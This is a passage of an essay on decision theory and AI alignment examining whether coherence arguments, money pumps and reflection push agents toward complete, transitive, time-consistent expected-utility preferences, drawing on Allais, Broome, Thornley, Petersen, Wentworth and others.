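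u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.89u(1) + 0.10u(5), so 0.11u(1) > 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5).

Preferring D to C means that

0.90u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.89u(0) + 0.11u(1), so 0.01u(0) + 0.10u(5) > 0.11u(1).

These contradict each other, whatever the utilities are.

Weaker axioms can accommodate the choices Allais described. In a theory that the philosopher Lara Buchak defends, the agent starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function of the chance of doing at least that well. A cautious agent might square that chance. If the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5, A scores 1 and B scores 0.99² × 1 + 0.10² × 0.5 = 0.985, while C scores 0.012 and D scores 0.015. The agent therefore chooses A over B and D over C without contradiction. Theories of this family still don't accommodate the mother's preference because, as Bradley and Stefánsson point out, they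 imply State Dominance when a planner uses them to rank distributions among several people.

### Absolute priorities

Some people think that no amount of money could justify taking a life. An agent could similarly minimise deaths first and consider paperclips only to break ties. Let A be a death, B one paperclip and no death, and C a million paperclips and no death. Continuity requires some probability p at which {pA, (1−p)C} ~ B. If p is above zero, the gamble risks a death, so the agent prefers B. If p is zero, the gamble is C, which the agent prefers to B. No value of p makes the agent indifferent, so no utility function represents its preferences.

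An agent with a utility function must accept a small enough risk of the death to get the extra paperclips in C. If C has utility 1, B has 0 and the death has −1,000,000,000, the agent will take the risk whenever the probability of the death is below about one in a billion. A larger penalty lowers this threshold but never makes it zero.

An absolute priority on preventing deaths may rarely differ in practice from a huge finite penalty, since an agent that can't tell one chance in a trillion from zero would behave much the same with either. An absolute priority is also awkward because paperclips would hardly ever affect the agent's choices. They would matter only between options with exactly the same chance that someone dies, and almost everything an agent does slightly changes that chance.

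Reflection still would not make the agent give up its priority. It would foresee that a successor with a finite exchange rate between lives and paperclips might some day risk a life for paperclips, so it would reject that successor for the same reason that Gandhi rejects the pill. Its values are therefore stable even though they violate continuity. If we drop continuity but keep the other three axioms, a list of utility functions can represent such an agent, with each later function used only to break ties in the ones before it.

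### Values that depend on the alternatives

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin argue that even "worse than" may fail to be transitive. In a sequence of pains that starts with a year of torture at an intensity of 100, each step reduces the intensity by 10 per cent and doubles the duration. Many people would judge each new pain worse than the one before, since it is nearly as intense and lasts twice as long. After 40 steps, the pain is a mild ache with an intensity of about 1.5 that lasts about 1.1 trillion years. Yet many of the same people think a year of torture is worse than a mild ache of any length.

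These judgements form a circle. An agent that multiplied intensity by duration would avoid it by choosing the torture, which scores 100 against about 1.6 trillion for the ache. Someone else might avoid it by denying that every step makes things worse. Temkin explains the circle by saying that which considerations matter depends on the options being compared. Duration matters a lot when comparing two similar pains, but much less when comparing torture with an ache. Transitivity excludes values that work this way.

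*Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) discusses at length an everyday example from Broome. Maurice would rather stay at home than visit Rome, because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because it would be cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home. Choosing Rome over the mountains seems to him cultured, not cowardly.

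### Describing the outcomes more finely

The usual defence of the axioms is that these examples describe the outcomes too crudely. Maurice does not have one option of staying at home but two, depending on whether it makes him a coward. His ranking is then

home without cowardice ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home with cowardice,

where ≻ means that he prefers the option on the left. This ranking has no circle.

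The mother, too, can distinguish "Maya gets the treat by a fair draw" from "Maya gets the treat because her mother chose her". If the first has utility 1 and the second 0.8, and the same utilities apply to Tom, tossing the coin has an expected utility of 1 and choosing a child has 0.8. Allais's chooser can distinguish getting nothing from the more painful outcome of getting nothing after turning down a certain million. If the three prizes have utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5, B has a lower expected utility than A as long as the more painful outcome has a utility below −4.

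In the mother's case, the new description also explains how she can be consistent over time. In Machina's story, the child who loses the toss asks for another, pointing out that his mother preferred tossing a coin to giving the treat away. If she ignored the first toss, she would have to agree, and neither child would ever get the treat. She answers that he has had his chance. She cares about the past toss, so she later carries out the plan she made.

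Bradley and Stefánsson accept that Diamond's case calls for a careful description of the outcomes, but they doubt that this is enough, because someone still has to say exactly how to redescribe them and whether the result is consistent. One difficulty is that the vNM axioms require preferences over every lottery that can be built from the outcomes, including one that is certain to give Maya the treat "by a fair draw", which no mother could arrange.

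### When any behaviour is coherent

Redescription can also make people's preferences consistent when they seem to need correcting. Filipović imagines an investor, Herb, who cares only about his returns. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of odd feelings about each pairing. Herb can say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes. He can then rank the first at the top and the second at the bottom, and his preferences no longer form a circle. Any circle of preferences can be removed this way, so transitivity no longer excludes any pattern of choice.

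Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, made a similar argument in 2018 against the idea that capable machines must have goals because they must be coherent. Any machine, even a robot that twitches at random, maximises the expected value of some utility function over complete histories of the world. One such function awards a point each time the robot does what it actually does in that situation. The robot then gets the highest possible score, though it need not be trying to achieve anything.

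Ngo (2019), in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept*, largely agrees with Shah. He notes that the vNM axioms concern an agent's preferences at one moment, between hypothetical outcomes of which only one can occur. To apply them to behaviour over time, one has to decide what counts as an outcome. Suppose someone pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the outcomes are complete histories, this person may simply prefer histories that include a round trip. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, compares such a person to an airline passenger who pays to end up where the journey began and has no complaint.

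The problem remains even if the outcomes are snapshots of the world at a single instant. The traveller comes back to San Francisco older, perhaps sunburned, and with new memories. No one is ever in exactly the same state twice, so some difference between the states can always explain a circle of choices. We can call the traveller incoherent only if we decide that these differences don't matter. Ngo later lost confidence in the distinction between histories and snapshots as he had defined it, but he stood by the broad argument.

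This result concerns what an observer can infer from behaviour. An agent with settled preferences between all lotteries over complete histories can still violate the axioms. The robot's utility function is also useless for prediction, because writing it down requires already knowing what the robot will do. A rule that allowed only simple utility functions would exclude this function, but the axioms don't require simplicity.

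*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* calls the argument in Shah's essay technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and having goals. Grace, too, thinks that coherence arguments still push agents towards consistently making certain favoured outcomes more likely. This is plausible for an agent that already cares mostly about results, because paying to travel in circles would leave it with less of what it wants, but it gives other agents no reason to start caring mostly about results.

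### Broome's dilemma

Broome (1993), in *Can a Humean be moderate?*, turns the problem into a dilemma for followers of Hume. An extreme Humean thinks that no preference or combination of preferences is irrational. A moderate Humean agrees about single preferences but thinks that some combinations, such as circular ones, are irrational. People who regard the vNM axioms as the whole of rationality and as neutral between goals are moderate Humeans.

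If agents may distinguish outcomes however they like, a moderate Humean has to accept every pattern of choice, as an extreme Humean does. Otherwise, some rule must determine which differences between outcomes can matter. Broome suggests two such rules. The first treats outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The second lets agents distinguish outcomes freely but requires them to be indifferent between any two that don't differ in that way. Both rules imply that some preferences are irrational in themselves, which Humeans deny.

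Such a rule could favour some values over others. If it required indifference between pain on a Tuesday and the same pain on a Wednesday, the man with the Tuesday operations would be irrational. If it forbade valuing the number of paperclips for its own sake, a paperclip maximiser would be irrational too. Both results would come entirely from the rule about outcomes, not from the axioms.

Broome can accept this, since he is not a Humean. He thinks a difference between outcomes matters when it makes one better or worse. If staying at home really is cowardly, it is worse, and Maurice may count it as a separate outcome. Filipović replies that the test gives no clear answer in harder cases. Suppose Maurice would spend his evening at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. We must already know whether it is reasonable for him to mind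 before we can decide whether this makes staying at home a different outcome.

### Humean replies

In *Rational preference*, James Dreier (1996) tries to save the moderate view without restricting what people may care about. If Maurice prefers home without cowardice to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering, transitivity requires him to prefer home without cowardice to mountaineering. He can never face that choice, because staying at home is cowardly whenever mountaineering is the alternative. But he can imagine that staying at home would not be cowardly and ask himself which he would prefer. If he would still choose the mountains, or had never noticed that his preferences were circular, cowardice does not explain them and he is irrational.

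This shows that transitivity can still exclude something. In *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, Mamou (2018) objects that the test depends on knowing which outcome to divide. He imagines Mauricette, who makes the same choices as Maurice but for different reasons. She loves skiing and prefers Rome to the mountains, but in Rome she gets homesick if she could have stayed at home. For her, Rome rather than home changes with the alternatives, so she fails Maurice's test although her preferences seem just as reasonable. Dreier could ask her to check every such comparison, but Mamou thinks this would demand too much of her.

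Filipović's more damaging objection is that Herb could easily have all the imaginary preferences Dreier requires, and his choices would look just as circular. Dreier's test can therefore expose someone who offers a false excuse, but it allows any pattern of choices to someone who sincerely has the matching preferences. A Humean might be content with coherence restricting the whole set of an agent's preferences, including some the agent could never act on, but not its behaviour.

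Mamou replies that decision theory starts from a description that includes everything the agent cares about, and tests whether the agent's preferences are consistent. It was never meant to determine how to describe a problem. Maurice must say whether cowardice matters to him, and can't use both descriptions at once. A separate theory would have to determine which descriptions are acceptable, and Mamou admits that Humeans might lose the argument there instead. But if the only test is what matters to the agent, Herb passes again.

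Money pumps cannot settle how to describe the outcomes, because they only work once we have decided what counts as the same outcome. Suppose Maurice is about to go mountaineering. He pays a dollar to go to Rome instead and another dollar to stay at home. Someone then offers him the mountains again, which makes staying at home cowardly, so he pays a third dollar to go. He is back where he started and three dollars poorer, even though his redescribed preferences are transitive. Broome compares this to stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, because the last offer spoils the outcome he has just paid for.

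Filipović draws the opposite conclusion, that money pumps can only test preferences between things people can trade, such as trips and shares. He would describe outcomes in those terms and accept that reasonable people sometimes have circular preferences. Someone who takes the first acceptable offer and stops will not keep trading around the cycle. Filipović also cites a review by Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig of more than 100 studies of people who violated the axioms, which found no evidence that anyone had used these people as a money pump. That is weak evidence about an agent whose rivals are looking for its mistakes, but it suggests that violations need not be harmful in ordinary life.

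### Restricting outcomes to future states

Yudkowsky uses circular travel as an example of incoherence. Ngo infers from this that Yudkowsky can't be counting complete histories as outcomes, and must instead mean something like states of the world, described by the features people usually find important. Ngo knows of no coherence theorem that requires an agent to care about states instead of histories, and of no compelling argument that highly capable agents will do so.

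The restriction excludes many reasonable goals. Ngo gives the example of an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for the next thousand years. No snapshot of the world would show whether she had succeeded, because records of earlier readers might be missing or false. Shah suggested to him the example of a musician who wants to play a great song from beginning to end. Playing the last note while falsely believing they had played the rest would not satisfy the musician. Ngo thinks that people who care about duties or virtues also care about histories, and that almost everyone does to some extent.

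| Goal | The agent may describe outcomes as it likes | Outcomes are future states of the world |
|---|---|---|
| As many paperclips as possible | Allowed | Allowed |
| Readers for a book in every year | Allowed | Excluded |
| A treat given by a fair draw | Allowed | Excluded, except as a wish for evidence of a fair draw |
| A round trip for its own sake | Allowed | Excluded |

Under the restriction, the mother could still want a future in which both children remember a fair toss. But a rigged toss that nobody discovered would produce the same memories, so she would have no reason to prefer the fair one and would care only about whether the toss appeared fair.

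The coherence axioms are close to neutral between goals if agents may describe outcomes for themselves. They favour consequentialist goals if a theorist allows only future states of the world to count as outcomes, because only those goals rank options by such states alone. There may be other reasons to expect machines to care about future states. For example, developers who reward a system for its results may well produce one that cares about results. That would be an effect of the training, and developers who rewarded honest procedures might produce something else.

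## Must stable preferences rank everything?

Completeness, the first of the vNM axioms, requires that an agent comparing any two options either prefer one or find them equally good. It excludes anyone who cares about two things but has no rate for exchanging one for the other. Many people seem to have such preferences, and Bales, Cohen and Handfield, in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, call incomplete preferences "ubiquitous in ordinary life". If agents that can change themselves always end up ranking everything, reflection favours values that include a rate of exchange between any two things the agent cares about.

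### Gaps and ties

Suppose a woman can have either a Fabergé egg, A, or her long-lost wedding album, B, and prefers neither to the other. She might find them equally good, as most people would find two piles of ten dollar bills. In that case, a small improvement to one should make her prefer it, just as anyone would prefer eleven bills to ten. But if someone adds a dollar to the egg, making A+, she may prefer A+ to A and still have no preference between A+ and B. Philosophers call this a preferential gap, and an agent with at least one such gap has incomplete preferences.

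She still has to choose something, but her choice might not reveal a preference, because she could toss a coin. The small improvement is a better test, though it relies on assumptions such as transitivity. Someone who found the egg and the album exactly equal, but didn't prefer A+ to the album, would have complete preferences that violate transitivity. Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, worked out which conditions of rationality such tests need to reveal a gap in preferences. They conclude that the tests need not reveal any obstacle to choosing rationally.

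Gaps can arise when several ways of valuing things seem reasonable. *Incomplete Preferences, Global and Local* (Mandler 2025) describes people who accept more than one utility function and reach no verdict when the functions conflict. Suppose one function gives the egg 5 and the album 8, another gives the egg 8 and the album 5, and both add 0.01 for a dollar. If the woman prefers an option only when both functions rank it higher, she will prefer the egg with a dollar (A+) to the egg alone (A), but have a gap between the album and either version of the egg.

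### The money pump and how to block it

Suppose she owns A+. A dealer offers her the album for it, and she agrees, since she doesn't prefer A+ to the album. The dealer then offers her the plain egg for the album, and she agrees again. She now has A, when she could have kept A+ by refusing both trades. Her plan was a dominated strategy, because another available plan was better by her own preferences.

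Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) sets a strict standard for such arguments. They must show that an otherwise rational agent who violates some requirement would, in some possible situation, pay for something it could have kept for free, despite knowing in advance which decisions it would face. The argument against circular preferences meets this standard easily, because the agent prefers what it is offered at every step. The woman's preferences allow her to make both trades but don't require either.

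The philosopher Elliott Thornley therefore proposes a policy of never choosing an option that is worse than one you have already turned down. The woman turned down A+ when she swapped it for the album. The plain egg is worse than A+, so under this policy she keeps the album. This does not go against her preferences, because she does not prefer the egg to the album.

Thornley argues that the policy can't conflict with her preferences if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what she will be offered, and she can predict her own later choices. Suppose she turned down Z and now has to choose between X and Y, where X is worse than Z. The policy rules X out, which conflicts with her preferences only if she prefers X to Y. But then she also prefers Z to Y, so both options are worse than Z. Since she could foresee this, she would have chosen Z and never faced the choice between X and Y.

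Agents often don't know what they will be offered. The policy may then fail, but so may any other policy. An investor with complete preferences can sell a share the day before its price doubles, and the loss is due to ignorance, not to their preferences.

Gustafsson defends completeness with a version of the money pump that adds a principle of caution. Under this principle, an agent should avoid any position where it could make itself worse off and could gain nothing. The woman should therefore keep A+, because swapping it for the album could leave her with A but not with anything she prefers to A+. A critic replied that she can take the album and then refuse the last trade. The reply seems right for anyone who can rely on their later self, but the principle makes more sense for people who expect to forget their plans or lose their resolve.

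The dispute also affects the other axioms. Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all assume complete preferences, so none of them applies to an agent whose preferences are incomplete.

### What the theorems prove

Writers on AI often appeal to "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent is liable to follow dominated strategies unless it acts as if it maximises expected utility. Thornley argued in 2023 that none of the theorems they cite proves this.

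| Theorem | What it proves | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern | An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function represents them | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Savage; Bolker and Jeffrey | Similar results that do not take the agent's probabilities as given | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book arguments | Agents whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any limit on preferences |
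| Cox | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any limit on preferences |
| Complete class theorem | A policy is undominated if and only if it maximises expected utility for some assignment of probabilities | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that stable preferences must rank everything. It concerns policies, which specify what the agent will do after each possible observation. The proof represents each policy as a list of numbers, giving its utility in each possible state of the world. It then uses a plane to separate the available policies from any that would beat the agent's policy, and the slope of this plane gives the probabilities of the states. An agent with gaps in its preferences has no single utility for each outcome, so its policies cannot be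 represented as such lists.

In the comments on Thornley's essay, Rohin Shah objected that theorems always have assumptions, and he offered a small theorem of his own. If an agent has a price for every swap between two possible worlds, and no series of swaps can return it to where it started with less money, then its preferences can't run in a circle. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out circular preferences is much less than showing that the agent maximises expected utility. Shah had himself noted that an agent with a price for every swap already has complete preferences. By the end they agreed on nearly everything except whether other writers had made a serious mistake. Shah thought those writers had merely left out an assumption, and that he had already made much the same criticism as Thornley by arguing that coherence doesn't require an agent to have preferences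 at all.

Yudkowsky objected that what matters is whether an agent follows dominated strategies, not whether a utility function can represent it. No one can exploit a rock either, he said, but only because it doesn't want anything. He asked for an example of a powerful agent that was incoherent in its actions and still undominated. Thornley replied that one can treat a rock as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. His own example was an arbitrarily powerful agent with a gap like the one between the egg and the album. Yudkowsky wanted to see what such an agent would do in different situations. The woman's case gives a simple answer. If she has A+ and is offered only the album in exchange, she may accept or refuse, but if she accepts, she will then refuse to trade the album for the plain egg.

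Another commenter thought that an agent like this hardly differs from one that maximises expected utility. Thornley agreed that a single gap makes little difference, but said that an agent can have any number of gaps and still avoid dominated strategies. He also accepted that the most powerful agents people can build may well be close to maximising expected utility. His main claim, and the one that matters for reflective stability, was that money pumps give a powerful agent with gaps no reason to lose them later.

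*Let's look for coherence theorems*, a reply to Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, tries to state the disputed claim precisely and finds a counterexample to it. A player can pass and get nothing, or play by naming a whole number. If the number matches a hidden one, the player suffers a loss, and otherwise wins a prize. Passing is undominated, because any number the player names might be the hidden one. But suppose the prize adds 1 to the player's utility and the loss subtracts 1,000,000. There are infinitely many numbers, so whatever probabilities the player assigns, some number has less than a one in two million chance of being the hidden one. Naming that number has positive expected utility, so no one who maximises expected utility would pass.

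This counterexample doesn't need a gap, since the player ranks all three outcomes. But it depends on an infinite range of hidden numbers, and the essay leaves open whether the claim holds for games with a fixed maximum length. One commenter thought that a player who turns down such favourable odds must be doing something wrong, even if passing is technically undominated. Another doubted that Thornley's policy works well outside simple trades. Under the policy, someone who rejects a first suitor and finds all the later ones worse would refuse them too. If this person doesn't rank being single against any of the possible marriages, staying single is not dominated, but it might be a poor way to live.

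### Contracts that fill gaps

An agent can avoid every money pump and still do badly by turning down good offers. John Wentworth and David Lorell argue that agents with gaps in their preferences do this, and that these agents can gain by making a contract with themselves to fill the gaps. Wentworth and Lorell picture such an agent as a committee whose members each have complete preferences and can each veto a change.

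Wentworth had earlier used markets as an example of systems that nobody can pump for money but that do not act like a single agent. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, retells his argument with Wentworth. One trade would take a pepper from Alice and give Bob two mushrooms, so Alice vetoes it. Another would give Alice three peppers and take two mushrooms from Bob, so Bob vetoes it. If they accepted both, Alice would gain two peppers and Bob would break even. Alice could then give Bob a pepper, leaving each one pepper better off.

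Soares adds a case in which Alice and Bob can't trade with each other. They will get one of two offers, with equal probability. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If they agree beforehand to accept whichever offer comes, each can expect to gain $499,999.50. Soares argues that sufficiently intelligent agents who value money would find a way to make such an agreement.

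The same reasoning applies within a single mind. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, imagines Mira, who loves both marbles and matchsticks, for very different reasons. Suppose that every morning she has an equal chance of one of two offers. The first is five marbles for one matchstick, and the second is five matchsticks for one marble. Since she has no exchange rate between the two, she doesn't prefer to accept either. These are the average daily results of her possible plans:

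| Plan | Marbles | Matchsticks |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both offers | 0 | 0 |
| Accept both offers | +2 | +2 |
| Accept only the first | +2.5 | −0.5 |
| Accept only the second | −0.5 | +2.5 |

Accepting both offers gives Mira more of everything, on average, than refusing both. Accepting only the first suits someone who values a marble more than five times as much as a matchstick, and accepting only the second suits someone with the opposite view. If offers came at many different rates, each of the best plans would suit a narrower range of exchange rates. With enough variety, Mira could do as well as possible only by acting as though she had a single rate. If she bound herself to that rate, she would have filled the gap.

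Mira might object that on any particular morning, she doesn't prefer either possible result of accepting to keeping what she has, since either would leave her with more of one thing and less of the other. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, turns this thought into a principle called Negative Dominance, which holds that if someone prefers one lottery to another, they must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman proves that when preferences have enough gaps, this principle conflicts with the independence axiom. Mira could therefore refuse a single morning's gamble if she were willing to give up independence.

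That defence fails over a longer period. If Mira accepts every offer for 100 mornings, she will gain about 200 marbles and 200 matchsticks on average, and the chance that she ends up with fewer of either is less than one in a billion. She prefers nearly all the likely outcomes to the result of refusing every time. Wentworth and Lorell are right that an agent with gaps in its preferences should not refuse every change that it doesn't prefer.

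Uncertainty also causes other trouble for gaps. Suppose a coin toss determines which of two closed boxes holds the egg and which holds the album, and someone then tapes a dollar to the left box. Apart from the dollar, both boxes offer the same chances of the same prizes. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson, 2025) discusses a principle that, roughly, requires people to prefer gambles with better chances of good outcomes, so it favours the left box. Yet the woman knows that if she could see inside the boxes, she would have no preference between them, whichever way the coin had landed.

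### Choosing between whole plans

Sami Petersen argues in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) that agents can collect gains like Mira's without first filling the gaps in their preferences. He distinguishes two kinds of safety. An agent is unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss. It is opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when its preferences would allow it to.

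His rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to whole plans. At each point, the agent considers the plans still open to it and acceptable by its preferences, and excludes any that were worse than another such plan at an earlier stage. It may then follow any plan that remains. The woman with A+ has three plans: keep it, swap it for the album and stop, or swap it for the album and then for the plain egg. The third is worse than the first, so she may follow either of the first two.

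Sami Petersen proves that agents using this rule are opportunistic under each of the three standard accounts of how to make a series of choices. A naive agent picks the best plan at every step without considering whether it will follow through. The proof for this agent assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. A sophisticated agent predicts its later choices and works backwards from them, and the proof for it doesn't need that assumption. A resolute agent adopts a plan at the start and follows it even if it would later prefer to do something else, so the result follows almost immediately.

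He said that Wentworth and Lorell go wrong by using an agent that looks only one step ahead and abandons its default option only for something it prefers. If Mira were like this, she would refuse every offer. If she compares whole plans instead, she sees that refusing everything is worse than accepting everything, and rules it out. She can still choose among the other three plans in the table, and her preferences don't favour one exchange rate over another.

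Wentworth replied that this only moves the problem to the point when the agent picks a plan. After that, the agent will behave as though it had complete preferences that fit the plan. If Mira has decided to accept only the first kind of offer, anyone watching her will conclude that she values marbles far more than matchsticks.

Sami Petersen compares this to a mule that is both hungry and thirsty and can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule did not prefer hay when it set off. New choices can distinguish an agent that can't rank two options from one that is indifferent between them. Suppose an agent has to choose from A, A+ and B, and picks either A+ or B. An observer might model it as indifferent between those two. If it then has to choose from A+, B and an improved B+, under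 this model it will certainly choose B+, because B+ is better than B. An agent that can't rank A+ against B or B+ might still choose A+.

Both points seem correct, but they are about different questions. Wentworth's point is the important one for people who have to live with a machine, because they care about what it does after it has chosen a plan. But reflective stability concerns which values an agent would keep, and following a plan does not by itself give the agent a new preference.

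An agent may also discover options that it had never considered. For example, it might turn down A+ for B, believing that B is final, and then learn that it can swap B for A. To avoid ending up with something worse than the A+ it turned down, it must keep B, although it doesn't prefer B to A. Its earlier choice has then settled one that its preferences left open. Sami Petersen shows that this effect has a limit. If we sort the options into classes so that the agent can rank any two options in the same class but none from different classes, its choice will always remain open between at least the best options from each class, however many new options appear. An agent that can't rank eggs against albums would therefore remain free to choose either the best egg or the best album.

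### Safe from exploitation, but stable?

An agent that never accepts a dominated plan might still be willing to change its preferences. In the discussion of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, a commenter imagined an agent that has to choose between A and B, knowing that it can later trade B for A+. The agent has a gap between A and B, but it must choose B first because A+ is better than A. The commenter argued that agents will look for such trades across their gaps, and that an agent that failed to use them would notice and modify itself. Petersen answered that the agent may still end up with either A+ or B. It has no reason to favour one over the other, so its gap remains.

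The answer shows that the agent doesn't need to fill its gap, but not that it would refuse to. Suppose the woman can press a button that will make her prefer albums to eggs. Pressing it would get her the album, which she was already free to choose. By her present preferences, pressing the button is neither better nor worse than leaving it alone. Like Yudkowsky's satisficer, she is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable.

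Now suppose she has pressed the button, and someone offers to restore the gap. She would refuse because, with the gap restored, she might choose the egg, which she now ranks below the album. Gaps are therefore easier to close than to open. If an agent often changes itself at random in ways that its present preferences allow, its gaps will tend to disappear over time, even if no one ever exploits it and it never has a reason to fill them.

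A small cost could prevent this, however. If pressing the button costs a cent, the woman does better by choosing the album without pressing it, so an agent that plans ahead will not pay to fill a gap. A small benefit has the opposite effect. If ranking everything slightly reduced the computation her decisions required, she could adopt whichever ranking led to the result she was going to pick anyway, and decide with less computation. Whether gaps survive reflection may then depend on how much computation decisions require.

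The philosopher Adam Bales considers an agent with circular preferences that is designing a successor. The agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. To make the successor's preferences transitive, it might make the successor prefer A to C. The successor would then pay to swap C for A, which is a change for the worse by the first agent's preferences. The first agent therefore has a reason to object to this design, whereas an agent that did not rank A against C would have no such objection.

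Bales doubts that the threat of exploitation will push advanced AI very far towards satisfying the axioms. A flaw in an agent's preferences is dangerous only if someone knows about it and both wants to exploit it and can. Such a person could often use lies or threats instead, which also work on agents with coherent preferences. The survival of companies under competition is some evidence for this view, because their boards often decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences even when every member's preferences are transitive. Avoiding exploitation also takes computation and effort that developers might do better to use for something else, such as teaching a system about finance.

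He still expects some pressure towards coherence, mainly in situations that an AI often faces or where exploitation is a serious risk. This pressure would affect some gaps in its preferences more than others. An AI that trades commodities all day would probably acquire a precise exchange rate between copper and tin, but might never need one between scientific knowledge and natural beauty.

### What would be lost

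The woman might now refuse $1,000 for the album and accept $10 million, with no settled view about much of the range in between. If she made her preferences complete, and always preferred more money to less, she would refuse every offer below some exact figure and accept every offer above it. She might regard this as a loss, because part of what the album means to her is that it doesn't have a price.

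Filling gaps in an agent's preferences can therefore change what it values, and the axioms don't determine the result, just as they don't when circular preferences are repaired. Mira could settle on trading one marble for one matchstick or for four. An accident of training or the first offer she received could decide the rate, and she would then have reason to protect it. The pressure towards completeness favours values that allow trade-offs, but it doesn't favour marbles over matchsticks.

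The same could happen on a much larger scale. An agent might have no preference between a future in which people stay on Earth in small communities and one in which they settle other planets. While the gap remains, the agent has no reason to give anything up to bring about one instead of the other, and a slight improvement to either would not change that. Some researchers hope to use such gaps to make machines accept being switched off. Once the gap closes, the agent either prefers one future or finds them exactly equal, in which case a slight improvement to either would make the agent prefer it. If reflection closed every such gap, no stable agent could be permanently undecided between two very different futures.

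## Values tied to a time or to oneself

An agent can often leave a gap in its preferences alone because the gap does it no harm, but values that refer to "now" or "me" are harder to leave alone. They can bring an agent into conflict with its later self even if nobody tampers with the agent. Philosophers call such words indexicals because what they refer to depends on who uses them and when. Two people who each want "money for me" want different things, and a person who wants "money now" on Monday and again on Friday wants something different each time.

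### Impatience that reverses

Suppose an agent values a payment at its amount divided by one plus the number of days until it arrives. On day 10 it will have to choose between 100 that day and 120 the day after.

| | 100 on day 10 | 120 on day 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Judged on day 0 | 100/11 ≈ 9.1 | 120/12 = 10 |
| Judged on day 10 | 100/1 = 100 | 120/2 = 60 |

On day 0 the agent hopes to wait for the 120, but on day 10 it takes the 100. Economists call this hyperbolic discounting. Parfit (1984) calls the underlying attitude the bias towards the near, and quotes Hume, who said that he always resolved to prefer the greater good when an action was a year away, but that his resolve weakened as the time approached.

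The agent uses the same formula on both days, but the formula produces a different ranking each day, so the agent can't keep both its formula and its day-0 ranking. A later self with the same formula will make a mistake according to the day-0 ranking. The agent is in much the same position as Hortense, who knew that she would cancel her Tuesday operation.

An exponential discounter multiplies the value of a payment by a constant, say 0.9, for each day of delay. If it can have 100 on day 10 or 120 on day 11, then on day 10 it values the first at 100 and the second at 0.9 × 120 = 108. On day 0 both values are smaller by the same factor, at about 34.9 and 37.7, so it prefers the later payment whether it chooses on day 0 or day 10.

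Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, distinguished discounting an event by how far away it is from discounting it by its calendar date. He might, for example, look forward to champagne on 26 September because the day is close or because it is his birthday. The first reason grows stronger as the day approaches, while the second stays the same. Strotz showed that people who discount by distance will stick to their plans only if they discount at a constant rate (exponential discounting).

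Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended this to agents whose discounting changes with age. They proved that such an agent never revises its plans if and only if, at every age, it gives the remaining dates the same relative weights as it did at the start. Any pattern of weights tied to the calendar meets this condition. For example, an agent that cares about nothing after 1 January 2100 is consistent, but one that always cares only about the present step and the next is not. Lattimore and Hutter imagine offering the second agent a prize worth 1/2 now, 2/3 one step later, 3/4 the step after that, and so on. It always prefers to wait one more step, so it never takes the prize. An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 takes the prize at the third step, when its discounted value is highest (0.81 × 3/4 ≈ 0.61).

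Consistency over time therefore doesn't limit how impatient an agent can be. The vNM axioms don't exclude hyperbolic discounters either, because their preferences can satisfy all the axioms on any given day. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, make a similar point about economists' usual definition of rationality. They expect that an AI whose utility function emerges unpredictably from its code will almost certainly have time-inconsistent preferences, because most ways of discounting produce them. But developers' methods may not produce ways of discounting at random.

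### Freezing the ranking

People who foresee a reversal often try to bind themselves. Strotz cites savings clubs that pay poor interest, and his own choice to take his salary in twelve payments instead of nine, which meant forgoing interest he could have used. Those who can't bind themselves can still choose the best plan that they will actually follow. Strotz thought that uncertainty about the future makes people bind themselves less often, because they will also pay to keep their options open.

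An agent that can rewrite its utility function has a better choice. It can fix how it will weigh one payment against another while leaving open what it will do. Miller and Yampolskiy describe an AI that starts with the weight 1/(1 + t) for a reward t periods away and replaces it with

1/(1 + t + m),

where m is the number of periods since it made the change. If the agent in the example does this on day 0, then on day 10 it will value the immediate 100 at 100/(1 + 0 + 10) ≈ 9.1 and the later 120 at 120/(1 + 1 + 10) = 10. These are its original day-0 values, so it waits.

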